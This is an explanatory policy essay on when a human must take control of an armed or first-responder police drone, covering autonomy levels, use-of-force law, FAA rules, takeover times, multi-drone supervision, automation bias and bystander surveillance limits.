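# When a human must take control of an armed police drone

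## Police drones, weapons and the meaning of manual control

Police drones are small uncrewed aircraft that officers use mostly as cameras, for example to view crash sites, search for missing people and watch houses where suspects have barricaded themselves. The law review article *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) quotes a Bard College count of at least 347 state and local police, sheriff, fire and emergency units in the United States that had acquired drones by April 2017. Some forces have since started "drone as first responder" (DFR) programmes, which send drones from fixed docks to emergency calls, often before any officer arrives, and software now does more of the flying. Weapons on American police drones are still rare, but a few agencies and companies have mounted or proposed them. If an armed drone can fly itself,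 someone has to decide when a human must take control.

"Manual control" means that a person directly steers the drone or triggers its equipment, and that nothing happens without that person's input. But a drone does several things on a single job, and a person may do one of them by hand while software handles the rest.

### What a drone does on a police job

It helps to split the work into six functions:

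- Launch: starting the motors and leaving the ground, from an officer's hands or from a dock.
- Navigation: getting to a place without hitting anything. Two companies, DJI and DroneDeploy, have developed software that lets police drones patrol along pre-set routes.
- Finding a person: picking somebody out of the camera picture. Some police robots already carry facial recognition, or software that flags a person in a restricted area.
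- Following: staying with that person at a chosen distance.
- Aiming: pointing a camera, a nozzle or a weapon at the person and holding it there while both move.
- Triggering: releasing the spray, firing the weapon, setting off the charge.

Software can take over any of these functions without taking over the others. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe a spectrum of arrangements. At one end, an operator controls the robot remotely, perhaps with software that avoids obstacles even if the operator steers straight at them, or that helps the robot grip objects. Further along, the operator sends the robot to a location, monitors its progress and overrides it when necessary. At the far end, the operator sets only a high-level goal, such as patrolling an area, and the robot carries it out, sometimes unsupervised. They add that one robot can sit at different points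 on this spectrum for different tasks. A claim that a drone is "under manual control" is therefore incomplete without saying which function the operator controls.

The functions also affect one another. If software finds a man in a crowd, follows him and keeps a pepper-spray nozzle aimed at him, and an officer then presses the button, the officer has manual control of the trigger. But the software has already determined who will be sprayed, and the officer may know nothing about him beyond what is on the screen.

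### In the loop, on the loop, and Sinclair's levels

A system has a *human in the loop* for an action if it cannot carry out that action until a person decides on it. In one of Sinclair's hypothetical cases, an officer arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the trunk of her car. The drone follows her, keeping the best distance on its own. A second officer, back at the station house, watches live video and can deploy whatever tools the drone carries. A human is in the loop for using the tools, but not for following the officer.

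With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A drone flying a pre-set patrol route is an example if an operator at a screen can override it. The patrol continues if that operator looks away, whereas no tool deploys if Sinclair's station-house officer does.

That difference matters most when the drone fires a weapon. A person on the loop has to notice a mistake and step in before the action is over. That may be easy when a drone drifts off its route above an empty car park, but a weapon that fires in a fraction of a second leaves almost no time to stop it.

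Some proposals involve much less automation than either example. DroneLife (2025) reported on Campus Guardian Angel, a company that wants to keep drones with "less-lethal effects" inside schools. Operators at the company's headquarters, which may be many miles from the school, would manually steer a drone to a suspected shooter and disable him.

Sinclair's article sorts police robots into levels of autonomy:

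- A *remotely operated* robot has a human operator who takes in the sensor data, moves the machine and uses its tools.
- A *semi-autonomous* robot shares the work between a human controller and an onboard computer. The drone at the domestic violence call belongs here. For Sinclair the decisive point in this arrangement is the use of armed force.
- A *fully autonomous* robot reacts to what its sensors pick up, adjusts its later reactions as things change, and acts without human input.

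Sinclair places a human in the loop at the remotely operated and semi-autonomous levels. On-the-loop supervision falls within full autonomy rather than having its own level, and it varies by how far a person could still prevent the robot from acting after deployment. A drone with an attentive supervisor and a working stop button could therefore count as fully autonomous in Sinclair's scheme, though its manufacturer might call it "human-supervised". Statutes add further definitions, including one in a Texas law on deadly force.

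Sinclair derives a rule of thumb from these levels, that lethality should fall as autonomy rises. Remotely piloted and semi-autonomous devices working with a human partner could reasonably use force, up to deadly force. An autonomous device could probably use less-lethal tools, again only when working with a human, but Sinclair would not arm it with any weapon designed only to kill. The rule would still let software decide to pepper-spray someone as long as an officer was working alongside it. Sinclair explicitly assumes a near future in which robots sense, think and act almost as well as people. Without that large assumption, the case for letting a machine choose even a less-lethal weapon is much weaker.

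### Controlling a weapon, authorising it, answering for it

With a pistol, one officer usually decides to shoot, pulls the trigger and may have to defend the shot in court. With a drone, these roles may be divided among several people. The remote pilot controls the weapon. A senior officer may have to give *command authorisation*, meaning permission to use the equipment at all. Responsibility for the result might fall on the pilot, the commander, the city, or a company whose software chose the wrong target.

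Rules about deployment, firing or liability do not settle the other two. A department can require a chief's signature before anyone launches an armed drone and still let software decide when to fire. A rule that a human must press the button does not settle who pays when that person presses it wrongly. Sinclair suggests strict civil liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices, so that a victim's family would not have to prove negligence. That would address compensation but leave open who, if anyone, must be at the controls.

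### What police and companies have mounted or proposed

In the best-known American case, in July 2016, Dallas police attached a pound of C4 to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it into a parking garage and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Isaacs and colleagues recount that police abroad have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone in 2022 and later paused the work. It then bought a firm that markets drones with a "sound distraction system", which emits five bangs of 165 decibels each (a handgun shot is about 140). Another vendor, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot with a firearm. Police and companies have also turned to pepper gel, magnets that can pick up metal objects such as knives, and ramming people with the drone itself.

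Police robots can intervene physically without using a weapon. In September 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County sent a robot up behind a barricaded suspect and used it to take his rifle while helicopters and shouting officers distracted him.

Most of the drone payloads on this list are *less-lethal weapons*, which police use to stop or hurt a person without intending to kill. The word "less" is deliberate because these weapons can still kill. Sinclair cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin's warning that Tasers, sting-nets and foaming agents can do so unintentionally. State legislators have nonetheless distinguished between types of weapon. When Sinclair wrote, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had banned police from arming drones. Only North Dakota had explicitly allowed it, for less-lethal munitions such as tear gas, bean bags and Tasers.

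### The Fourth Amendment test of reasonable force

American law treats police use of force against a person as a "seizure", and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures. In the leading case, *Graham v. Connor* (1989), an officer named Connor stopped Graham on suspicion of stealing from a store. Officers handcuffed Graham and put him in a police car before a colleague returned from the store and reported that nothing was wrong. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. Connor could not have known what his colleague would find, so the discovery did not count against him.

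The FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the federal centres that train law enforcement officers, explains the questions that courts draw from *Graham*:

- How serious was the crime?
- Did the suspect pose an immediate threat to the officer or to others?
- Was the suspect actively resisting, or trying to escape?

Immediate threat is generally the most important factor, but courts also consider others, including the suspect's size, age and condition, the number of officers present and how long a struggle lasted. They allow for split-second judgments only where the situation called for them. In one of FLETC's examples, officers repeatedly shocked a mentally impaired man who sat on the ground holding a post, surrounded by police and hospital staff. He had committed no crime and the standoff was static, so the force was excessive.

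Distance changes how these questions apply to a drone. A pilot in another building is in no physical danger, so a threat to "the officer" has to mean a threat to someone else, and a threat to the drone is only a threat to property. The allowance for split-second choices also seems harder to justify when nobody near the suspect is at risk and the drone can back away. But the pilot knows only what the camera, microphone and software provide, and a court that refuses to use hindsight would presumably judge the pilot on that information.

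In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging police use of force must consider the totality of the circumstances, an inquiry that "has no time limit". A Texas officer, Roberto Felix, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. Under the ruling, a court reviewing a drone's use of force could also look at earlier events, such as any warnings the pilot gave or how long the drone had followed the person. The justices did not decide how much it matters if an officer helped create the danger, which could become important if a drone crowds someone who then lashes out.

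It may matter very little that the force comes from a machine, as long as a person makes the decision. After the Dallas killing, the law professor Seth Stoughton argued that if the circumstances justify lethal force, the method of delivering it is probably irrelevant in law. Sinclair largely agrees, and expects the serious problems to begin when the human role shrinks or disappears. The wording of *Barnes* gives this some support, since the judgment describes what is under review as "the officer's choice in that moment". If software made the choice, a court would have to look for an earlier human decision, perhaps in the launch or in the settings.

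Critics worry that armed drones would lead police to use force more often. One of them, Matthew Guariglia, argued in 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that officers already use force with few consequences even when they have to face "a fellow human" and draw a weapon. A drone would remove even that hurdle. Supporters see this distance as a benefit because it keeps officers out of danger. Both effects could be real, but the test is poorly suited to measuring either because it judges one incident at a time, after the fact. It also doesn't set a fixed point for a *handover*, the moment at which control of a function passes from software to a person. In *Barnes* the Court repeated that excessive-force law has no "on/off switch".

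### The federal rule on dangerous weapons

Congress passed the other relevant law, Section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act, in October 2018. The section, a note in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, prohibits a person from operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA, the agency in charge of American airspace, authorises it. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation.

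The definition of a dangerous weapon comes from the federal criminal code. *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019), an FAA warning to the public, explains that the definition covers any item that people use to cause death or serious injury, or that could readily do so, and lists guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples. An explosive charge plainly qualifies. Pepper gel and Tasers are harder to classify, and the answer may depend on how readily a particular device can cause serious harm at the height and range from which a drone would use it. A magnet seems to fall outside the definition. Ramming raises a different problem, because a drone that hits someone with its own frame may not be "equipped" with anything.

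The exception for authorised flights has been used in farming and land management. The FAA's *LOA A130, Authorization to Operate an Unmanned Aircraft System* (2023), a notice to the agency's own safety offices, dealt with aerial ignition systems, which start controlled fires from the air. The FAA classed these systems as dangerous weapons, so operators had to apply for a letter of authorisation to fly them. Evidently a device can count as a weapon under section 363 even if nobody intends to use it against a person.

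Police probably need permission under section 363 like anyone else. The rule applies to "a person" and contains no exemption for law enforcement. The main aviation provisions of Title 49 define "person" to include a governmental authority, but section 363 is a note outside those provisions and does not define the word. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), which represents American officers, appears to read the rule the same way. In February 2026 it urged the FAA to use its section 363 power to authorise drones with "de-escalatory capabilities" for trained police, so that a department could send a drone instead of an officer into a credible threat to life. This is a lobby group's reading and not a court ruling, but it carries some weight because the group had good reason to claim an exemption and asked for authorisation instead.

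The ban also applies only to aircraft. The Dallas robot ran on the ground, and Sinclair points out that no federal agency has a role like the FAA's for ground robots.

Section 363 sets no handover point either. It governs what a drone may carry, so an authorised drone could fire on a command from a pilot or from software without breaching its text. The FAA could presumably make human control of the trigger a condition of authorisation, but Congress did not require it to. Federal officials did once require manual control of police drones, but only of their steering. Under a 2013 memorandum between the FAA and the Justice Department, police drones had to be remotely piloted, in daylight, within the operator's sight and no higher than 400 feet.

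## Drones sent to emergency calls: when the pilot takes over from the autopilot

Police drones already switch between autopilot and human control every day, but these drones carry only a camera and perhaps a speaker or a spotlight. A DFR drone can leave its dock and cross a city on autopilot before a remote pilot takes over the camera or the controls. A clumsy handover usually loses a few seconds of video, but the consequences could be much worse if the drone were armed.

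Departments want these drones mainly because officers are slow to arrive. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a technology-testing centre backed by the US Justice Department, cites New Orleans, where average response times rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023. (The city's police have also published a policy allowing armed drones.) In Brookhaven, Georgia, drones took 70 seconds on average to arrive in 2024 and got there first on 72% of the programme's calls. Tucson began a one-year trial in December 2026 and expects its drones to arrive within two to three minutes (Cree, 2026, *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*).

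Drones also save officers' time. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* reports that about 24% of calls need no officer once a drone has viewed the scene. That figure comes from established programmes' own data, and it depends heavily on which calls they send drones to.

### A call, step by step

The first decision is whether to send a drone. In Brookhaven, a communications operator listens to the live 911 call and runs through a mental checklist that includes the type of call and the safety of the officers on their way. If a drone would help, the operator asks a pilot stationed on a rooftop to launch one.

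CJTTEC describes software called Aerodome, owned by the police-technology company Flock Safety, that can decide whether a 911 call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. The same brief calls automatic dispatch "without the need for human involvement" the next evolution of DFR. The capability is already on sale, but in most programmes a person still chooses the calls.

Agencies then launch the drone in one of three ways. A pilot at the launch site can start it by hand, a pilot in a distant control room can start it remotely, or a signal such as a gunshot detector's alarm can trigger it automatically. Remote and automatic launches are quick. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) gives a launch time of as little as 20 seconds for the three docks in Sterling Heights. Miami Beach has been testing a system in which an officer at a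 traffic stop asks for backup and the drone flies to the location broadcast by the officer's body camera. In that system, the officer on the street makes the decision instead of the pilot.

The pilot may have very little to do while the drone is on its way to the scene. With software from the manufacturer BRINC, staff type in an address or drop a pin on a map, and the drone flies there while the pilot monitors it and can take over.

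When the drone reaches the scene, somebody has to work out what is going on. The pilot can take over only the camera, panning and zooming while software holds the drone still, or can take over the steering as well. In Miami Beach, a civilian employee flies the drone and studies the video while a sworn officer handles the radio.

Control can also pass from the pilot back to the software. Drones from Skydio, a large American manufacturer, return home automatically when the battery runs low or the connection drops. Dock-based drones can land and recharge without anyone touching them. Staff then log the flight and may check the aircraft for damage.

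Agencies differ in how much of this they automate. Miami Beach still flies most missions by hand because its streets are tight and its pilots coordinate closely with officers, whereas Redmond, Washington, operates mainly autonomously. Both buy from Skydio, so the equipment alone doesn't determine when the pilot takes over.

### What a federal waiver permits

The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, Part 107, require the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight. This typically limits the area a launch site can cover to a radius of 1 to 1.5 miles. A DFR programme run from a desk needs a waiver to fly "beyond visual line of sight", which agencies now usually get under Part 91 of the regulations. CJTTEC reckons that a waiver can extend the radius to three miles or more.

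According to Skydio's sponsored article *The BVLOS revolution continues*, the waivers usually require the drone to stay below about 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft seldom fly, and to carry a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast.

Waivers became much easier to obtain in April 2025, when the FAA introduced a process that approves most applications within a week. Agencies previously had to apply up to 90 days ahead. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, gives figures collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The FAA granted 976 DFR waivers between 2018, when the first programme began, and April 2025. By February 2026, over 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained one under the new process alone.

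The list of waiver holders includes fire departments and other emergency services, though, and some of the police departments on it have not yet launched a programme.

EFF interprets the rush as a shift from human-flown surveillance to autonomous flight. That seems right about the direction, but the waiver mostly concerns distance. A pilot with a waiver could still steer by hand from the dock to the scene and back. The waiver does remove a practical obstacle to automation, since a department had little reason to automate the trip when somebody had to keep the drone in sight.

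### What agencies require of the pilot

Under *Operations*, a chapter of the California Highway Patrol's drone manual, a supervisor must first permit the deployment, but the remote pilot decides whether to start, continue or end the flight. Before takeoff, the pilot must plan the drone's autonomous flight path, keep it clear of obstacles and power lines, and pick a safe place to land if the battery or the link fails. Crews must normally program the drone to return to its launch point if it loses the control signal. If anyone spots a possible collision or a risk of injury, the pilot "shall abort the mission and take immediate action to resolve" it.

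None of these duties requires the pilot to steer by hand at a particular stage of the flight. The pilot is responsible for the whole operation, but software may fly all of it unless something looks dangerous. This is sensible for a camera drone, because aborting the flight is nearly always safer than continuing. It works less well as a model for the use of force, because an injury may already have happened by the time the pilot sees the risk.

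The California Highway Patrol avoids that problem by banning any use of force with a drone. It also interprets the federal ban on dangerous weapons as covering "less than lethal munitions", which the statutory definition does not clearly include. Brookhaven, Chula Vista in California and Montgomery County in Maryland also rule out weapons in their published policies.

The FAA's Part 107 certificate requires a written exam but no flying, so departments add their own training, which varies. Miami Beach requires at least 80 hours. Montgomery County starts with a 40-hour course and later adds field training and 20 hours on operating remotely.

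The federal pilot's certificate may matter less in future. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Part 108, a planned FAA rule for commercial drones, would drop the individual pilot's certificate and make the operating organisation responsible for training. "Flight coordinators" would monitor the flights. If police programmes adopted the same approach, the human who must take over might be someone whose job doesn't normally involve flying.

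### How long a takeover takes

Most research on takeover time concerns cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this work, found that average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The range is probably more useful than the mean, because takeover time varied a lot with the driver and the situation, and results differed substantially between real cars and simulators.

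The review also measures takeover time only until manual driving starts. A driver can grab the wheel in a second but may need much longer to understand why the car requested a takeover. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Drivers given five seconds reacted faster but drove worse than those given seven.

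Gundappa and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how a drone should ask its controller to take over, so they ran an online study. Participants saw a drone's camera picture surrounded by icons for readings such as altitude, wind speed and battery level. In one scenario, the drone becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude with a mountain in view. A controller who sees only the picture might climb to avoid the mountain, but the right response is to descend out of the wind.

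The researchers' alert began with a beep, and then a voice gave the reason for the request and the relevant icons lit up. People chose the correct response more often with this combination. Shortening the spoken sentence to a fragment ("Strong wind! High altitude!") made them neither faster nor more accurate, and lighting each icon only as the voice mentioned it slowed them down.

The design allowed 17 seconds, with ten for the alert and up to seven for the person to respond. The researchers chose that limit rather than measuring how long people need, and the participants were picking solutions on a screen, not flying. Still, the allowance is several times the average for cars. An older field trial, which DroneLife reported in 2016, also suggests that people need longer with drones than with cars. Its participants took about 15 seconds on average to react to an intruding aircraft. Pilots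 spotted it from farther away than non-pilots but were no quicker to decide what to do.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour) and its pilot needs five seconds after an alert to understand the situation and take control. The drone travels 75 metres in that time. It would travel about 41 metres if the pilot took 2.72 seconds, the average for cars, and 255 metres if the pilot took the full 17 seconds.

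A drone can stop and hover while it waits for the pilot, which a car on a motorway can't safely do. That removes most of the danger to the aircraft, but the people below keep moving. Someone running at five metres per second covers 25 metres during a five-second takeover, and by then may have put down whatever they were holding or run in among other people. A pilot who has already half decided to use force before taking over would be relying on out-of-date information.

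### One pilot, several drones

All of this assumes that the pilot is free when the alert comes. Federal rules normally come close to ensuring that. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, one person may not steer, command or act as observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. The FAA has been looking at ways to loosen this restriction for years. To inform such a change, ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that does research for the agency, studied single pilots with several drones.

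In September 2025 the FAA let Las Vegas police have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once, and in 2026 it gave similar approvals to 12 more agencies, including those in New York and San Francisco. Skydio, whose drones Las Vegas uses, describes the pilot's new job as less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, argues that better automation could let agencies expand without hiring an operator for every drone.

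The best recent evidence that one pilot can supervise many drones comes from package delivery. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots employed by the delivery company Wing each supervised simulated flights in two one-hour sessions. They had about 27 to 31 drones in the air on average in the first session and about 76 in the second. The researchers estimated workload from sensors that tracked heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. Workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. The researchers concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

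That conclusion looks too strong. Six people is a small sample for showing that something has no effect, and Wing was a partner in the research. Late in each session, the weather report on the pilots' screen changed to conditions in which they were supposed to pause operations. The pilots had a manageable workload and had been told roughly when to expect an update, but they were looking elsewhere and often took some time to notice it. A few still hadn't paused the system more than two minutes later.

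Delivery pilots also have an easier job in that they don't have to interpret what people on the ground are doing. An earlier experiment, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that one experienced operator could monitor the flight health of up to 15 drones. The researchers ran a second study because someone also has to manage the cameras during a mission. *GURU* cites military field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots, and their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

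Communication demands affected workload more than the number of aircraft did, according to research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 and reported by Commercial UAV News. The number of drones may therefore be the wrong thing to count. If the finding is right, police pilots are at a disadvantage, because they have to keep dispatchers and officers informed while they watch the scene. Miami Beach's practice of giving the radio to a second person then seems wise.

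Researchers use "fan-out" to measure how many drones one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets, explains that it compares how long a drone stays usefully active with how long the operator must spend interacting with it. The simplest version divides the first by the second. If a drone needs ten seconds of attention in every 50, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and one pilot should be able to manage five drones. But this assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time.

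*Illustration 2.* Suppose a pilot has four drones and each needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others. Although they take up 80% of the pilot's time on average, two will often need the pilot at once. While the pilot is busy with one drone, the chance that none of the other three needs attention is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance that at least one does is about 49%.

The 20% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 5% per drone, the chance drops to about 14%, which is why good autopilots make it plausible for one pilot to supervise several drones. The assumption that each drone needs the pilot independently of the others is more worrying. Bad weather or a low-flying helicopter would affect several drones at once, so when one needs the pilot, others are more likely to as well.

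Skydio lets a pilot take manual control of any drone with one click, and pause, lower or recall the whole fleet with another. This works fairly well for camera drones, since three of them hovering for half a minute do little harm. But switching to manual control doesn't give the pilot an understanding of the scene, and pausing helps only if the drone isn't already in the middle of something that needs an immediate decision.

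### Automation bias

A pilot who is available and has plenty of time may still just agree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Suppose software marks a man in a crowd as the suspect from a robbery call and prompts the pilot to confirm, but the man's jacket is the wrong colour. A pilot searching the crowd unaided would probably pass over him, but a pilot shown a box around his face and a "confirm" button starts from the assumption that he is the right man. If the last 200 boxes were correct, checking the next one carefully may feel like a waste of time. Trusting a system that is nearly always right is reasonable, which makes the habit hard to train away.

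Long quiet stretches also make it harder for the pilot to take over. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, the human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs argues that people monitor automation poorly when little is happening, and that a sudden emergency can then startle them. *Avoiding automation surprise*, by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, examines what pilots need in order to intervene in automated drone flight. There is little direct evidence on automation bias among police drone pilots, so the size of the effect in DFR work is unknown.

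Better alerts won't necessarily solve this problem. The spoken explanations that Gundappa and colleagues tested helped people choose correctly, presumably because the explanations were true. If the software was wrong about the scene, a fluent explanation might make its mistake more convincing. A pilot needs to be able to check the software's proposal against an independent source, such as the unmarked video, the original 911 call or an officer at the scene.

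### What "a human must take over" leaves open

If a rule for armed drones said only "a human must take over before the drone uses force", a pilot could comply by clicking on a video feed half a second before the weapon fired, after spending the previous minute on three other calls. The pilot would control the trigger but would not really choose who was hit, as with the pepper-spray nozzle that software aims and an officer triggers.

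To rule that out, the requirement would have to specify which functions the pilot must control and for how long. For instance, it could require the pilot to control the camera and the aiming, as well as the trigger, for some minimum period before using force. Nobody has measured how long that period should be for an armed police drone. The 2.72-second average from cars is a poor guide because it covers only the time until the driver starts to steer.

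The rule would also have to either forbid the pilot from supervising other aircraft or require someone else to take responsibility for them before the pilot takes control. It would also need to specify what the drone does until the pilot is ready. Hovering is usually good enough for an unarmed drone. An armed drone should presumably also keep its weapon disabled, so that it can't use force automatically if the pilot is late or distracted.

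This would be a drawback in the emergencies that supporters of armed drones care about most, where a gunman may be shooting people while the pilot gets oriented. That is a reason to keep the takeover short, but it supports assigning a dedicated pilot to the drone from launch at least as well as it supports letting software fly it first.

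## Watching bystanders: what software may do without a pilot

A pilot who is about to use force has to check for bystanders as well as watch the suspect, because someone nearby may be about to step into the spray or under the drone. The drone's camera also records people as it passes over them, and software can count, follow or identify people who have nothing to do with the call.

Watching bystanders just before police use force requires different rules from watching them at other times. Bystanders are safer if someone looks at them carefully just before force is used, but the rest of the time the worry is that police look at them too much.

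### What software can pick out of a video

Detecting people is routine for software. In July 2026, Andy Greenberg and Dhruv Mehrotra reported in WIRED on leaked video from San Francisco police drones. When they ran object-detection software on the video, the software counted 34 people in one frame of a downtown intersection.

According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with Skydio's chief executive, a human user chooses the target by clicking on a person or vehicle, and the drone then tracks it.

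Software can also search for a person without face recognition. *Durham's drone debate* (Davis, 2026) quotes Robert Gaddy, a university police chief, on cameras that can find a suspect in a black shirt and blue pants "from frame to frame". Gaddy was describing camera networks in general, but a drone's video can be searched the same way. Licence plates are easier still to search for. Flock Safety added plate reading to its drones in 2025, and EFF points out that this took very little extra software.

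Face matching is also technically possible, though the latest police trial does not involve drones. A speaker quoted by People's World said that Axon began testing live facial recognition on body cameras in December 2025.

The evidence is thinnest for weapon detection. Companies sell software that looks for guns in footage from fixed security cameras, but there is little public evidence of police drones doing this automatically. It is probably harder from the air, because a pistol seen from 200 feet up may cover only a few pixels and the person's body may hide it.

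Most of this analysis can also happen after the flight. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told WIRED that a human may not have time to study every frame of drone video, but an AI can. A rule about what the pilot must do during the flight would not cover this later analysis.

### Checking who is near the suspect

Little published guidance explains how a drone pilot should check for bystanders before using force. The Washington and San Francisco policies discussed below both rule out force by drone, so neither needs to cover these checks.

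Part of the check is counting people, and software is probably better at this than a pilot who is also talking to officers. It can also keep counting while the pilot looks at the suspect. But it can't count people the camera doesn't show, such as somebody under an awning or behind a van.

Someone also has to work out who those people are. During one San Francisco chase, a drone watched two people at a McDonald's who had left the suspect's car a few minutes earlier. They might have been accomplices or accepted a lift without knowing the man was a suspect. Software can track them both, but the video alone doesn't show whether they are suspects or bystanders.

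If software wrongly reports that the area is clear, somebody may get hurt, whereas a false report of a bystander keeps the weapon locked and delays police. It therefore seems reasonable to let software block the use of force by itself, but to require a person to decide that the area is clear. The trade-off between delay and risk to bystanders is hardest during a shooting in a crowded place such as a school corridor.

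### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose that a drone could flag weapons fairly well. It might still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

*Illustration 3.* Software scans 1,000 people at a street festival, and one of them has a gun. The software flags 95% of armed people, and it also flags 1% of unarmed people by mistake. (These rates are invented.) On average it produces:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alerts
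- 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false alarms

About 9% of alerts are correct (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99)). Roughly ten out of eleven are for unarmed people.

This happens because armed people are rare in the crowd, so even a small error rate among everyone else swamps the one correct alert. The same software would do much better outside a bar where a caller had correctly reported a gun. With ten people there and one of them armed, it would produce 0.95 correct alerts for 0.09 false ones, and about 91% of its alerts would be right. Police therefore have much better grounds for trusting an alert when other evidence has already narrowed the search. (Callers make mistakes too. On one of the San Francisco flights, sent to a "person with a gun" call, the camera settled on a man who seemed to be drunk.)

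A pilot who checks every alert may not catch the software's mistakes. If the software flagged a dark smudge in someone's hand, a pilot looking at the same smudge has no more information, and automation bias makes it tempting to agree. If the pilot approves every alert, the figure stays at 9%.

The check starts to help when the pilot can see something that the software couldn't. The pilot might zoom in, move the drone to a different angle or watch for ten seconds until the person turns round. If this closer look clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the correct alerts, about 0.90 correct alerts and 1.00 false ones remain, so 47% of confirmed alerts are right. This is a big improvement, but slightly more than half of the confirmed alerts are still false. The calculation also assumes that the pilot's mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, both would probably mistake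 a phone for a pistol if someone held it like one.

Even when the software correctly alerts that a person is armed, that person may not be threatening anyone, since carrying a gun is legal in much of the United States.

### Rules in Washington and Durham

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department has published a list of what its drones may and may not do. As of June 2024, the department didn't send drones as first responders. Officers already at an incident had to ask for one, and a senior official had to approve the request before an operator set out.

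The department allows drones to monitor crowds at large events, and their cameras may record individuals in the process. But it bans facial recognition, and operators may not track or identify people at a protest who are doing nothing unlawful. It also bans arming drones, even with less-lethal weapons.

These rules require a person to decide whether to launch the drone. After launch, they mostly limit how anyone may use the images, and they don't require the operator to steer the drone or point the camera by hand. A drone could follow the edge of a crowd on autopilot without breaking the rules, but a pilot who manually followed one peaceful marcher would break them.

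In June 2026 the city council of Durham, North Carolina, voted 6–1 for a $16 million, eight-year deal with Axon that includes six first-responder drones. Government Technology's *New Police Tech Contract Ignites Privacy Debate in Durham, N.C* reports that a member of the police technology staff told the council that the "only AI" in the proposal was automatic transcription.

Later that month, Durham adopted the limits described in *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026). The council will review all surveillance contracts, and new plate readers need its approval. Vendors may not train AI on the city's data, and the city keeps the encryption keys. The rules also limit camera drones and restrict the use and sharing of data for immigration enforcement. None of the reported limits requires that a pilot carry out any particular step. Durham adopted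 them by resolution rather than ordinance, which probably makes them easier to change and harder to enforce.

Putting limits in the contract makes sense if software can analyse footage long after the flight. The CLJC, a criminal justice centre at Berkeley's law school, argued in its review of that city's drone plan that policy language alone is not enough and that restrictions must be part of procurement. But this may be difficult. Kent, a critic also quoted in the People's World report, examined Axon's online agreements and concluded that the company publishes standard terms and doesn't negotiate them with individual customers.

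Other places rely on broad prohibitions. Howard County Police Department in Maryland prohibits "mass surveillance" that could violate First Amendment rights, and a draft policy in Syracuse, New York, reported by Central Current, bans "random surveillance". It isn't obvious when an ordinary flight across a city would count as either. North Carolina also generally prohibits drone "surveillance" of people and private property, but state law never defines the word, according to *An Update on Law Enforcement Use of Drones* (Welty, 2025).

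### The Policing Project's search rules

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted more precise rules for police robots, including drones. The first is that if an officer would need a warrant to enter a property or watch someone in a particular way, police should need one to do the same with a robot, except in an emergency or where another recognised exception applies.

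The project thinks drones need stricter rules than crewed aircraft. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police who looked into a backyard from a crewed aircraft had not carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, so they needed no warrant. Drones can fly lower and more quietly, and cost far less to run. The project would therefore require police to get a warrant, based on probable cause that the person or property was involved in a crime, before they use a drone to watch private property. Emergencies would again be an exception.

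This rule would clearly cover a drone that hovers over a suspect's yard. It is less clear how the rule would apply to the forty other yards the drone crosses on the way, because the proposal restricts surveillance "of that property" and a passing camera isn't aimed at any of them.

The project proposes that a state's attorney general, or another suitable official, write rules for following people over time and update them regularly. It doesn't set a limit itself because the technology is changing quickly, and it notes that short battery life still makes long flights impractical. A fleet can partly overcome this, as in San Francisco, where four drones followed one suspect within an hour.

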